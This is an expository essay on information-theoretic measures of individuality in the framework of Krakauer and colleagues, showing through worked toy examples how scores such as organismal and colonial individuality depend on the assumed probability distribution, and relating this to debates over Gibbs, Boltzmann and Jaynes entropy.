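# How Shannon-information measures of individuality depend on the assumed probability model

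## What information measures of individuality compute, and what they must be given

Information measures of individuality are formulas that score how much information a part of the world, such as a cell, an ant colony or a machine, carries from its own past into its own future. Researchers hope to use the scores to decide what counts as one thing and where it ends. The formulas belong to the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and they take probabilities as input. A particular organism with a particular past does not come with probabilities, so someone has to supply them, and different choices give different scores.

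### Individuals without membranes or offspring

Biologists usually identify an individual by its boundary, such as a membrane or skin, or by its ability to reproduce. Neither test works in every case. Most worker ants never reproduce. A virus reproduces only by taking over a host cell's protein-making machinery, and the active virus consists largely of parts that the host encodes. A human body contains about as many microbes as human cells. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, palaeontologists still argue over whether some soft-bodied animals, known from fossils more than half a billion years old, were single organisms or colonies of smaller ones.

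Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use the examples of ants, viruses and microbes to argue that features like cell membranes may be particular systems' solutions to the problem of staying intact. Defining the individual by one of these solutions rules out, in advance, any system that stays intact in another way. In the ideal case they describe, visitors to another planet could identify its individuals from a quantitative survey, with almost no prior idea of what life there was like.

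Krakauer and his colleagues propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. The closer the amount comes to the maximum, the better the evidence that the thing at one moment and the thing at the next are the same individual. On this account, individuality comes in degrees and can occur at any level of organisation, from molecules to cultures. One individual can also contain another, so an ant and its colony may both qualify. Krakauer, then president of the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the candidates include companies, cities, artificial intelligence and theories. Maxwell Ramstead, then a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, thought this breadth was partly a weakness, because a definition that applies equally well to any kind of system needs something more to distinguish organisms from hurricanes. He also doubted that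 an organism could use these quantities to keep itself in existence.

### Entropy and mutual information

Three quantities do all the work. Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a variable $X$ before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

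$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. The result of a fair coin toss and a photograph of that result share 1 bit of information, while two independent tosses share none.

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X,Z)$$

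The readings of two thermometers in the same room share a good deal of information, but almost none once you know the room's temperature. Conditioning can also increase shared information. For example, if a staircase lamp has two switches, each set up or down at random, and is lit when they agree, the mutual information between one switch and the lamp is 0 bits. Conditional on the other switch, it is 1 bit, because the two switches together determine whether the lamp is lit.

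### A system, an environment and two mechanisms

To apply these quantities to a candidate individual, Krakauer and colleagues divide the world into a system $S$ and an environment $E$, each with finitely many possible states, and let time run in steps. A mechanism for the system, $\varphi(e,s;s')$, gives the probability that its next state is $s'$ when its present state is $s$ and the environment's is $e$. Another mechanism, $\psi(s,e;e')$, does the same for the environment. An initial distribution $\mu(s,e)$ gives the probability of each pair of starting states. Multiply these along a history and you have the probability of the whole history:

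$$P(s_1,e_1,\dots,s_n,e_n) = \mu(s_1,e_1)\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\varphi(e_k,s_k;s_{k+1})\,\psi(s_k,e_k;e_{k+1})$$

A probability model assigns a probability to every joint state and history of the system and its environment. Information measures of individuality are calculated from this model.

The mechanism and the input distribution are separate parts of the model. The mechanism determines which states tend to follow which. The input distribution gives the probabilities of the present states of system and environment that go into the mechanism. At the first step it is $\mu$, and at later steps it is the distribution the mechanisms have produced from $\mu$.

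Krakauer and colleagues point out that anyone with the full distribution can recover the mechanisms from it as conditional probabilities. This works only for combinations of states with a probability above zero, because the distribution doesn't specify what a mechanism would do in a situation that never arises.

The model also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one and that the mechanisms stay the same from step to step. Given the present states of system and environment, their next states are assumed to be independent of each other. An organism that learns fits the model only if its "state" includes everything that learning changes.

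### Four measures from one total

How much do the present states of system and environment, taken together, reveal about the system's next state? Call the answer $T$, for total. It is the mutual information between the pair of present states and the next state:

$$T = H(S_{n+1}) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n,E_n)$$

Now look at the two present states one at a time. If you look at the system first, your uncertainty drops from $H(S_{n+1})$ to $H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n)$, and then, when you look at the environment as well, to $H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n,E_n)$. Each drop is a mutual information, so

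$$T = I(S_{n+1};S_n) + I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n)$$

Look at the environment first and the same total splits differently:

$$T = I(S_{n+1};E_n) + I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n)$$

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The shares differ because information you could get from either state alone goes to the state you look at first, while information you can get only from both together goes to the second. Krakauer and colleagues take their measures from these two splits.

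| Measure | Formula | What a high value should pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal individuality, $A^*$ | $I(S_{n+1};S_n)$ | Strongly self-organizing things such as mammals and birds |
| Colonial individuality, $A$ | $I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n)$ | Things that persist through continuing exchange with their surroundings, such as ant colonies and coral reefs |
| Environmental determination, $nC$ | $I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n)$ | Things that outside conditions hold together, such as tornadoes |
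| Non-trivial informational closure, NTIC | $A^* - A$ | Systems that carry information about their environment and need little new information from it |

$A^*$ measures all the information the system's present state provides about its next state, including any that the environment's present state also provides. $A$ measures only the information that the system's present state adds once the environment's present state is known. Neither can exceed the entropy of the next state, $H(S_{n+1})$, so a system whose state is always certain scores zero on both, however well it persists.

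Krakauer and colleagues test the measures on a toy model in which system and environment each have two states. When the environment is random, a system that responds strongly to it scores high on $nC$. When the environment has memory, so that its present state resembles its last one, the same kind of system scores high on $A^*$ and low on both $A$ and $nC$. The system has in effect stored the environment's recent past, so its state predicts how the environment will next affect it. In this example, then, the type of individual depends on the environment as well as the system.

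The overlap between the measures is easier to see through partial information decomposition, an extension of Shannon's theory that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the total into four parts: shared information, which either system or environment alone would give you ($SI$); information that only the system has ($UI_S$); information that only the environment has ($UI_E$); and complementary information, which takes both together, like the two switches of the staircase lamp ($CI$). Then

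$$A^* = SI + UI_S,\qquad A = CI + UI_S,\qquad nC = CI + UI_E,\qquad \mathrm{NTIC} = SI - CI$$

Complementary information counts toward both $A$ and $nC$. Therefore, if a system's next state depends on itself and its surroundings the way the lamp depends on its switches, the system scores high on both colonial individuality and environmental determination, and the two scores can add up to more than the total. Theorists still dispute how to compute the four parts, but this doesn't affect NTIC, which is the difference between two ordinary Shannon quantities, $A^*$ and $A$.

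### Closure, and where the names come from

When $nC$ is zero, the system is informationally closed, meaning that if you know its present state, the environment's present state adds nothing to your prediction of its next one. A closed system can still share information with its environment. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) proposes that conscious processes are those with positive NTIC. It calls closure trivial when system and environment are independent, and non-trivial when the environment's present state carries information about the system's next state that the system's own state already contains. This reading follows from the chain rule, because NTIC also equals $I(S_{n+1};E_n) - nC$, the information the environment has about the system's future minus the information it adds once the system's present state is known.

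Chang and colleagues, following earlier work by Bertschinger and colleagues, explain that a system can produce the same result by running an internal model that stays synchronized with its environment or by passively copying an environment that is predictable anyway. For example, a lamp might repeat, one step late, the position of a switch that flips at every step. The switch controls the lamp completely, but anyone who knows the lamp's present state also knows its next one, so $nC$ is zero, and NTIC is positive for anyone unsure where the cycle began. Chang and colleagues expect copying to work less well in realistic cases, where a system sees its environment only in part and through noise, and they argue that modelling can then reach a higher NTIC. Still, NTIC alone does not distinguish modelling from copying. Krakauer and colleagues remark that closure does not require causal independence,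 but the lamp is a counterexample to their further claim that an individual with minimal $nC$ becomes completely insensitive to its environment.

Others dispute what counts as a good score. *Community First Theory*, a 2026 paper on cells and the collectives they belong to, rejects zero information flow from the environment as a test of autonomy because an isolated system would also pass. Its preferred sign of a real agent is a collective that carries information about the cell's future, together with an NTIC near zero. Chang and colleagues would interpret an NTIC near zero as a low level of consciousness.

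The word "autonomy" has been used for both $A$ and $A^*$. Krakauer and Zanotto (2009), in *Viral individuality and limitations of the life concept*, a chapter that the 2020 paper dates to 2006, used it for $A^*$. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, in *Autonomy* (2008), used it first for $A$, though they conditioned on the environment's history as well as its present state. They kept both formulas because each suits a different situation. $A$ suits a system that cannot influence its environment, provided the two do not interact synergetically in the way the lamp's switches do. $A^*$ suits a system with full control over its environment. They found that when system and environment influence each other, it is ambiguous which caused the correlations, and they offered a "causal" version of the measure for cases where the interaction structure is known. Organismal and colonial individuality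 therefore began as two measures of one property, meant for different causal situations, and were only later used to distinguish two kinds of individual. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, still call both measures autonomy.

Closure in this sense and NTIC both date back to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues. According to *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020), that paper suggested that NTIC might capture an abstract notion of modelling, regardless of the modeller's internal structure.

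These measures do not yet determine the boundary between a system and its environment. $A^*$ and $A$ never decrease when part of the environment is moved into the system, so maximizing either one would end with the whole world in the system. A usable criterion also needs a penalty on size. *The Information Theory of Individuality*, in its 2014 version by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, aimed to extract boundaries automatically. The 2020 version leaves both the penalty and the algorithm to future work.

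### One history and no distribution

Each of these formulas is a function of the joint probabilities of $S_n$, $E_n$ and $S_{n+1}$. Krakauer and colleagues begin from "measurements from a stochastic process", but a stochastic process already includes the probabilities of its possible histories, which are the hard part to obtain. A biologist who watches one colony from spring to autumn records only one history. Without further assumptions, that record yields only the distribution that assigns probability one to what happened, under which every entropy, and therefore every measure, is zero.

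An ensemble is the set of possible or actual histories, with their probabilities, to which the observed history belongs. A realization is one actual history from the ensemble, and it is normally all we can observe of a concrete system. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) notes that the measures of Krakauer and colleagues require an ensemble, and proposes a rival notion of individuality for single realizations. It is based on algorithmic information, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object, which involves no probabilities.

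Researchers who stay with Shannon information usually rely on two assumptions to estimate ensemble probabilities from a single realization. A process is stationary if it has the same probabilities at every time. A stationary process is ergodic if averages over time, along almost every realization, equal averages over the ensemble. A stationary process need not be ergodic. For example, if you draw one coin from a bag with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins and toss it forever, the probabilities are the same at every toss. But your run is all heads or all tails, so you can't learn from it that the ensemble probability of heads is one half.

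To score artificial agents during training, Ingel and colleagues halt the learning so that the mechanism stays fixed. If they know the transition probabilities, they compute a stationary distribution and use that as the input. Otherwise, they count how often each combination of states occurs in a sample.

Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, object to using the observed distribution because it depends on the initial conditions and, outside a steady state, on how long the process has run. They want a number that reflects the mechanism alone, so they use intervention, setting the present states from outside instead of observing the values they happen to take. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* similarly points out that, for agents that perform tasks, the measured values depend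 on the task environment and so are not intrinsic properties of the agents.

The probabilities can be interpreted objectively, as facts about the world such as frequencies or physical chances, or epistemically, as an observer's degrees of belief or states of knowledge. Krakauer's public remarks suggest both interpretations. Quanta Magazine describes the goal as an objective metric based on a system's intrinsic dynamics. In the Santa Fe Institute's *What is an individual?* (2020), a press release for the same paper, Krakauer compares natural selection to measurement in quantum mechanics and concludes, "What we find depends on what the observer is capable of seeing."

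## How one mechanism gets different values under different distributions

Each measure needs two things: the mechanism $\varphi$, and the joint distribution $P(s,e)$ of the present states of system and environment. To see where the distribution enters organismal individuality, $A^*$, first average the mechanism over the environment:

$$\bar\varphi(s;s') = \sum_e P(e\mid s)\,\varphi(e,s;s')$$

This is the probability that a system now in state $s$ will next be in state $s'$, for someone who can't see the environment. Then

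$$A^* = \sum_{s,s'} P(s)\,\bar\varphi(s;s')\,\log_2\frac{\bar\varphi(s;s')}{P(s')}$$

The input distribution enters twice. $P(s)$ weights the system's states, and $P(e\mid s)$ is part of $\bar\varphi$, so $\bar\varphi$ depends partly on the system's surroundings even though it looks like the system's own rule of behaviour. Colonial individuality, $A$, and environmental determination, $nC$, can also be computed from $\varphi$ and $P(s,e)$ alone. The environment's mechanism $\psi$ appears in none of the formulas, so it can change a score only by changing how often each pair of present states $(s,e)$ occurs.

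### A unit that never changes

Take a unit with two states, 0 and 1, that keeps its state forever, whatever the environment does. Let $q$ be the probability that it is in state 1. Its present state leaves no doubt about its next one, so $H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n)=0$ and

$$A^* = H(S_{n+1}) = h(q), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The function $h$ is called the binary entropy. At $q=0.5$, $A^*$ is 1 bit, the maximum for two states. At $q=0.1$, it is $0.1\times 3.32+0.9\times 0.152$, or about 0.47 bits. At $q=0$ or $q=1$, which describes one concrete unit whose state you know, it is zero. The mechanism is the same in each case and the object is as persistent as possible, but its score can be the highest or the lowest depending on $q$.

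The colonial score of the frozen unit varies too. Suppose a factory welds half its switches up and half down, and paints each switch's position on a sign next to it. If the sign counts as the environment, $A^*$ is 1 bit and $A$ is 0, because the sign already shows the switch's position. Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC), which is $A^*-A$, is then 1 bit, the maximum for a two-state unit. If the signs show random positions instead, $A$ rises to 1 bit and NTIC falls to 0.

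The same thing happens in larger systems. Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, computed the mutual information between past and future in networks of on/off elements. It is zero for a network that settles into a single state, and $\log_2 n$ for a network that visits all $n$ of its states equally often, each leading to a different next state. To avoid biasing the result, they use the stationary distribution as input, which the dynamics leave unchanged. This doesn't single out a distribution for the frozen unit, which never changes and so leaves every distribution unchanged. When a network has several stationary distributions, Varley and Hoel use the one with the largest attractor, a set of states in which the dynamics can end up. The frozen unit has two attractors of one state each, and both give zero mutual information.

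A real unit may never be perfectly frozen, so suppose that at each step it has a tiny chance $a$ of flipping from 0 to 1 and a tiny chance $b$ of flipping from 1 to 0. The unit then has exactly one stationary distribution, with $q=a/(a+b)$, and as both chances shrink with their ratio fixed, $A^*$ approaches $h(q)$. If the chances are equal, the score approaches 1 bit. If they are one in a billion and nine in a billion, it is about 0.47. The ratio of the two chances determines the score, even though someone watching the unit for a few thousand steps would probably not see a flip of either kind.

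Rescaling the score doesn't remove its dependence on the distribution either. Krakauer and colleagues take transmitted information close to its maximum as the evidence for individuality. If the maximum is the entropy of the next state, the frozen unit has a ratio of 1 for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, but for the concrete unit in a known state the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states, the ratio is again $h(q)$.

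Yang and colleagues measured how much the starting state matters in systems that do change. They used the 256 elementary cellular automata, rows of on/off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule on ten cells for 200 steps from every possible starting row and calculated the mutual information between one cell's consecutive states in each run. For some rules, the result varied so much between starting rows that they call the choice of initial conditions crucial.

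One of the 256 rules makes every cell keep its state. Any one run of that rule, analyzed alone, gives 0 bits. Pooling all 1,024 runs before calculating gives 1 bit, because each cell is on in half of them.

### A unit that its environment can flip

In the second example, the unit's update rule stays the same and only the environment's statistics vary. The unit keeps its state when the environment is 0 and flips when the environment is 1, so its next state is the exclusive or (XOR) of $S_n$ and $E_n$. The environment is 1 with probability $p$ at each step, independently of everything before, and the unit is in either state with probability one half. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the unit approaches these even odds from any starting distribution, because the random flips gradually remove any initial bias.

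Four entropies give all the scores:

- $H(S_{n+1})=1$, because the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
- $H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n)=h(p)$, because someone who knows the unit's state must still guess whether a flip is coming.
- $H(S_{n+1}\mid E_n)=1$, because someone who knows only that a flip is coming can't tell what it will produce.
- $H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n,E_n)=0$, because the two present states together fix the next one.

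Subtracting,

$$A^*=1-h(p),\qquad A=1-0=1,\qquad nC=h(p)-0=h(p)$$

| $p$ | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At $p=0$ the environment never flips the unit, so the unit is frozen again. The organismal and colonial scores tie at the maximum, and no information flows in from the environment. By $p=0.5$ the organismal score has fallen to zero, while the colonial score and $nC$ are equally high. The type of individual has changed from organismal to colonial, though only the environment's statistics are different. $A^*$ also measures predictability rather than sameness, so at $p=1$, where the unit flips at every step, it is 1 bit again.

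Here the partial information decomposition, which splits the total into four parts, is undisputed. The environment alone provides no information about the next state, so the shared and environment-only parts are both zero. That leaves $1-h(p)$ bits of unit-only information and $h(p)$ bits of complementary information. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the unit-only part falls from 1 bit to 0 and the complementary part rises from 0 to 1 bit.

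In the 2014 version of their theory, Krakauer and colleagues give XOR as the standard example of a system whose $A^*$ is smaller than its $A$, because neither system nor environment alone predicts much. That description fits $p=0.5$, but at $p=0.11$ the system alone predicts half of the information in its next state, and at $p=0$ it predicts all of it.

This dependence on the distribution can reasonably be defended. An environment that flips the unit at random makes the unit's future harder to predict from its present, and a theory of how things persist in their surroundings should account for that. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) postulates that the strength of an influence on a variable depends on how the variable responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. Mutual information then measures factual influence, the dependence that actually occurs. The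 paper contrasts factual influence with potential influence, which is measured by the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any input distribution could produce with the same mechanism.

Capacity, the maximum over $q$, is 1 bit for every frozen unit, including the concrete one in a known state, because it also counts states that never occur. The XOR unit's capacity still depends on $p$. The channel from its present state to its next one is $\bar\varphi$, which already contains $p$, so maximizing over the unit's own states again gives $1-h(p)$. Removing $p$ would require fixing the environment's probabilities as well, as Yang and colleagues do. But the calm and random environments then give the same score, and Krakauer and colleagues included the environment partly to tell such cases apart. If $p$ is kept, however, the XOR unit's organismal score falls short of the goal that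 Quanta Magazine attributed to Krakauer, a metric based on intrinsic dynamics.

### Krakauer's two coupled units

The toy model of Krakauer and colleagues has one system unit and one environment unit, each in state $-1$ or $+1$. Both update at the same time. The system's mechanism is a logistic rule, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p_S(s'\mid s,e)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2s'(\delta_S+\alpha_S s+\beta_S e+\gamma_S se)}}$$

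The bias $\delta_S$ favours one state over the other. The other three parameters are couplings, and each of them, acting alone, gives a familiar unit:

- With $\alpha_S$ alone, the unit tends to keep its own state. It is a noisy frozen unit.
- With $\beta_S$ alone, it copies the environment, one step late.
- With $\gamma_S$ alone, it responds to the product $se$, which is $+1$ when the two states agree. This is the staircase lamp with two switches, or the XOR unit with its states relabelled.

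A coupling of 2 makes the unit follow its rule with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, about 0.982. The environment follows the same kind of rule with its own parameters. In one figure, Krakauer and colleagues set $\alpha_E=\beta_E=\gamma_E=0$, which makes the environment random. In another, they set $\alpha_E=2$ and leave the other two at zero, which gives the environment memory. It then keeps its state with probability 0.982, so it changes about once in 56 steps. The system does not influence the environment in either case.

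With $\gamma_S=0$, Krakauer and colleagues find that organismal and colonial individuality are easiest to detect when $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_S$ are both high, but the two are hard to tell apart there. They separate as $\gamma_S$ grows. The colonial score becomes strongest where $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_S$ are low, the organismal score persists only at high $\alpha_S$, and $nC$ becomes almost the same as the colonial score. Environmental memory also produces the shift from $nC$ to $A^*$ described earlier.

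Krakauer and colleagues specify the mechanisms and couplings for these figures, but not the joint distribution of present states from which they calculated the scores. Their general scheme starts the process from "some probability distribution". The missing distribution matters because the system's mechanism is the same in both figures and the environment's mechanism enters none of the formulas. If both figures had used the same input distribution, they would be identical in every panel. The whole reported effect of environmental memory therefore comes from a change in $P(s,e)$.

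The reported results also rule out some candidates. Apply the chain rule in two ways to the information that the system's present state carries about the other two variables, and you get

$$A^*-A = I(S_n;E_n)-I(S_n;E_n\mid S_{n+1})$$

If the present states of system and environment are independent, the first term on the right is zero, so $A^*$ can't exceed $A$. Yang and colleagues reach the same result for uniform inputs, where $A-A^*$ equals the complementary information, which is never negative. But Krakauer and colleagues report high $A^*$ together with low $A$. The present states in their case must therefore have been correlated, which rules out a uniform distribution over the four pairs of states.

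The most likely choice is the stationary distribution. Every probability in the logistic rule lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the two units have exactly one stationary distribution and converge to it from any starting state. This choice is an inference, so anyone who reproduces the figures should say which distribution they used.

### One setting under two distributions

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a unit that only copies the environment's state. In this example, $\beta_S=2$, $\alpha_E=2$, and every other parameter, including the biases, is zero. Under each distribution below, the next state is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and it matches the environment's present state with probability 0.982. The total information $T$ is therefore $1-h(0.982)=1-0.130=0.870$ bits in every case.

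Under uniform inputs, the system's present state is independent of the environment's, and the system's next state depends only on the environment's present state. So $A^*=0$, $A=0$ and $nC=0.870$.

Under the stationary distribution, the present states of the system and the environment are both noisy copies of the environment's previous state, so they agree with probability $0.982^2+0.018^2=0.965$. The system's next state then matches its present state with probability $0.965\times0.982+0.035\times0.018=0.948$. This gives $A^*=1-h(0.948)=1-0.295=0.705$, and $nC$ is the remaining $0.870-0.705=0.165$. $A$ is still zero, because once you know the environment's present state, the system's present state adds no information about its next state.

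| Environment | Input distribution | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0.870 |
| With memory | Stationary | 0.705 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Random | Stationary (here also uniform) | 0 | 0 | 0.870 |

In all three rows, each unit spends half its time in each state. The rows differ only in the correlation between the units, which shifts about four fifths of the information from $nC$ to $A^*$. If the units with memory start from two independent coin tosses, the first row gives the scores at the first step and the second row gives them at every later step. If they start from a known pair of states, all the scores are zero at first and approach the second row as the environment's initial bias decays, halving about every 19 steps. Yang and colleagues object to this dependence on initial conditions and elapsed time.

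The 0.705 bits come from a unit whose next state doesn't depend on its present state, because $\alpha_S$ and $\gamma_S$ are zero. Under the rule in the older paper *Autonomy*, $A$ is the suitable measure for this unit because the unit can't influence its environment. Its $A$ is zero under either distribution.

Other settings are much less sensitive. With $\gamma_S=5$ and $\alpha_S=\beta_S=0$, the stationary distribution of the two units is itself uniform, whether or not the environment has memory. $A^*$ is zero, and $A$ and $nC$ are both about 0.999 bits, in every case the table compares.

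## Deciding what the probabilities stand for

Anyone measuring the individuality of a particular system, such as one bacterium or one ant colony, has to decide what the input distribution describes. On an objective reading, it describes how often each state occurs in a population of similar systems, how often it occurs in the system's own history, or the physical chance that the dynamics will produce it. On an epistemic reading, it describes what an outside observer believes about the system, or what the system's own model of its surroundings contains. Krakauer and colleagues ask whether ant colonies and viruses are individuals "in a deeper physical sense" or only because human perception favours certain kinds of aggregate, but they don't choose a reading, and the answer depends partly on which one they have in mind.

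Most of the difficulties arise in one simple case. Suppose a bacterium has a genetic switch. At each time step, a switch that is off turns on with probability 0.001, and a switch that is on turns off with probability 0.009. You have one such cell, and its switch is on.

### Counting other cells

The obvious way to get the probabilities is to count cells. If 10 percent of the cells in the flask are on, the probability of "on" is set to 0.1, and the cell's $A^*$ is 0.45 bits. The best argument for counting is that heredity and natural selection concern populations anyway, and that anyone can check the 10 percent by counting again. $A^*$ then measures how well a cell's present state predicts its next one, given the mix of states in that flask. For cells that rarely change state, it mostly measures how much the cells differ from one another.

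But the cell also belongs to other populations. Suppose it lives in a film on the glass where half the cells are on, and that nearly all of its grandmother's descendants are on.

| Population | Share of cells that are on | $A^*$ of the cell, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the flask | 10% | 0.45 |
| The film on the glass | 50% | 0.96 |
| Descendants of the same grandmother | 98% | 0.12 |
| Cells that are on now | 100% | 0 |

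Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One thing belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and nothing about the thing determines which class is right. Common advice is to use the narrowest class with decent statistics. Here that leads to the bottom row, because the narrowest class contains only cells in exactly the same state as this one, and the score there is zero.

The purpose of the study can determine the reference class. A microbiologist who wants to know how faithfully the cells in a particular flask keep their type should count the cells in that flask. The result describes those cells in general, and applies to any single cell only as a member of that group. The same question arises for an ant colony, which you could compare with the other nests in its meadow, with its whole species, or with ants' nests everywhere.

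### Counting moments in one life

Counting within the cell's own history avoids having to choose a class. The probability of "on" is then the fraction of time this switch spends on, and $A^*$ is an average over the switch's history. In the long run, the fraction is 0.1 and the score is again 0.45.

But few cells have a very long run. This switch stays on for about 111 steps on average and off for about 1,000. A cell that divides after thirty steps will most likely have been on throughout, so its frequency is 1 and its score is zero. The score of 0.45 applies to a cell that never divides. In *Beyond Bayes*, the neuroscientist Fiorillo (2012) objects more generally that it is unclear which finite period to count over, and that extrapolating a finite record to infinity assumes the world is stationary, which we seldom know.

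An ant colony poses a different problem, because it may never return to an earlier state. A queen founds it, it grows, it sends out new queens and it dies. If you describe it in enough detail every day for 200 days, no description will recur. Frequencies counted from that record make each day's state a perfect predictor of the next, and $A^*$ is $\log_2 199$, or about 7.6 bits, even if you shuffle the days first.

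### Chances in the dynamics

Physical chance seems better suited to a single case. If the switch flips because molecules happen to collide in a certain way, the 0.009 is a fact about this cell now, regardless of what other cells do or how long this one lives. The mechanism $\varphi$ is a list of such chances.

You still have to choose the distribution of present states. The switch is on now, so the probability that it is on is 1 and $A^*$ is 0. You could instead use the probabilities as they stood at some earlier moment, but $A^*$ then depends on which moment you choose. If the switch was known to be on at some starting time, $A^*$ is 0 at that time, 0.38 ten steps later and 0.96 eighty steps later, and it settles at 0.45 after several hundred steps. For a colony, you could count from its founding, which is a natural event to choose, but a biologist could equally well count from the last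 winter.

There is also a dispute about whether such chances exist. Fiorillo thinks that neuroscientists who call an ion channel or a neuron "random" are describing their own ignorance. An electrode outside a neuron records spikes that vary even when the input stays the same, so modellers treat the firing as a random process. An electrode inside the neuron shows the membrane voltage climbing towards a threshold before each spike, and much of the randomness disappears. The neuron is the same in both cases, so the difference in randomness must come from what each electrode measures. Fiorillo grants that physicists regard quantum events as truly random, though the physicist Edwin Jaynes doubted even that. The electrode example doesn't show that all apparent chances come from the instrument, but someone who relies on chances in a bacterium should have a reason to think that 0.009 would stay the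 same under a better microscope.

### Gibbs, Boltzmann and Jaynes

Physicists have long argued over a closely related question, which is what it means for one concrete thing, such as the gas in this box, to have an entropy. The exact positions and velocities of all its particles make up its microstate, $X$. Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy counts, by volume in the space of microstates, those that look the same as $X$ on a large scale. Willard Gibbs's entropy needs a probability density $\rho$ over microstates instead:

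$$S_B(X)=k\log \mathrm{vol}\,\Gamma(X),\qquad S_G(\rho)=-k\int \rho(x)\log\rho(x)\,dx$$

Here $\Gamma(X)$ is the set of look-alike microstates and $k$ is a constant. Gibbs's formula is Shannon's with an integral in place of the sum. According to *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy* (2024), neither Boltzmann nor Gibbs called this kind of expression entropy. Boltzmann called his the H-function, and Gibbs called his the average of the index of probability.

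Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, state the difficulty for Gibbs's version of entropy, which is that every classical system has a definite microstate but "does not 'have a $\rho$'". $A^*$ has the same difficulty.

The question of what the probabilities stand for rarely troubles physicists studying thermal equilibrium, because the two entropies nearly agree there. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* explains that the difference between them grows more slowly than the number of particles, so the entropy per particle is the same. Brown and Mackey (2015) find it "curious, and disturbing" that experimenters always measure a single system, yet Gibbs's ensembles lead to a sensible definition of equilibrium entropy.

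The probabilities in Boltzmann's H-function are the fractions of a single gas's particles at each position and velocity. You could treat a colony the same way, by counting the fraction of its ten thousand ants doing each thing. However, Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, proved that in equilibrium the H-function leaves out the effect of forces between particles, and that this error grows in proportion to the system's size. Counting ants would similarly leave out how the ants affect one another, which is most of what makes them a colony.

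The two entropies differ outside equilibrium. If $\rho$ evolves by the laws of mechanics, Gibbs's entropy never changes, whereas the second law of thermodynamics says that entropy tends to increase. Goldstein and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer Boltzmann's entropy, which does tend to increase. Jaynes used the same fact in a short proof of the second law. He described a gas in equilibrium by the distribution with the largest Gibbs entropy for its energy, and that entropy equals the gas's measured entropy. If the gas is then compressed without letting heat in or out, the distribution evolves by the laws of mechanics and its Gibbs entropy stays the same. Once the gas settles, its measured entropy equals the largest Gibbs entropy compatible with the new energy. The evolved distribution is compatible with that energy, so the measured entropy can't have gone down.

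By then Jaynes regarded statistical mechanics as a form of inference. In a 1957 paper he argued that the entropies of Boltzmann, Gibbs and Shannon follow from the same logic. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a commentary from the Santa Fe Institute's press, presents this as the step that made entropy a general concept. Jaynes's rule is to use the distribution with the largest entropy that fits what you know. If you know only that the bacterium's switch has two positions, you assign one half to each, and $A^*$ is 0.96 bits. After counting the cells in the flask, you assign 0.1 to "on", and $A^*$ is 0.45 bits. After looking at the cell itself, you get 0.

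This reading is attractive because it always supplies a distribution, even for a thing that has no population and no past. It is also less arbitrary than the word "belief" suggests. As Fiorillo summarizes Jaynes, logic is objective and information is subjective, so two observers with the same information must assign the same probabilities.

For Jaynes, entropy also depends on the variables you choose. In 1965 he gave the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments uses temperature, pressure and volume, while another uses temperature, strain and electric polarization. Each choice of variables has its own entropy function, so asking for "the" entropy of the crystal is meaningless until you say which variables you are using.

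Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, goes further with an invented case in which argon comes in two kinds that differ only in whether they dissolve in whifnium, an undiscovered element. Chemists today say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged. A chemist who has whifnium, and who mixes equal amounts of the two kinds, says that the entropy rises by $nR\log 2$, where $n$ is the number of moles and $R$ is the gas constant. Neither is mistaken, because they have put the same microstate into different reference classes. The reference class problem therefore affects the epistemic reading too.

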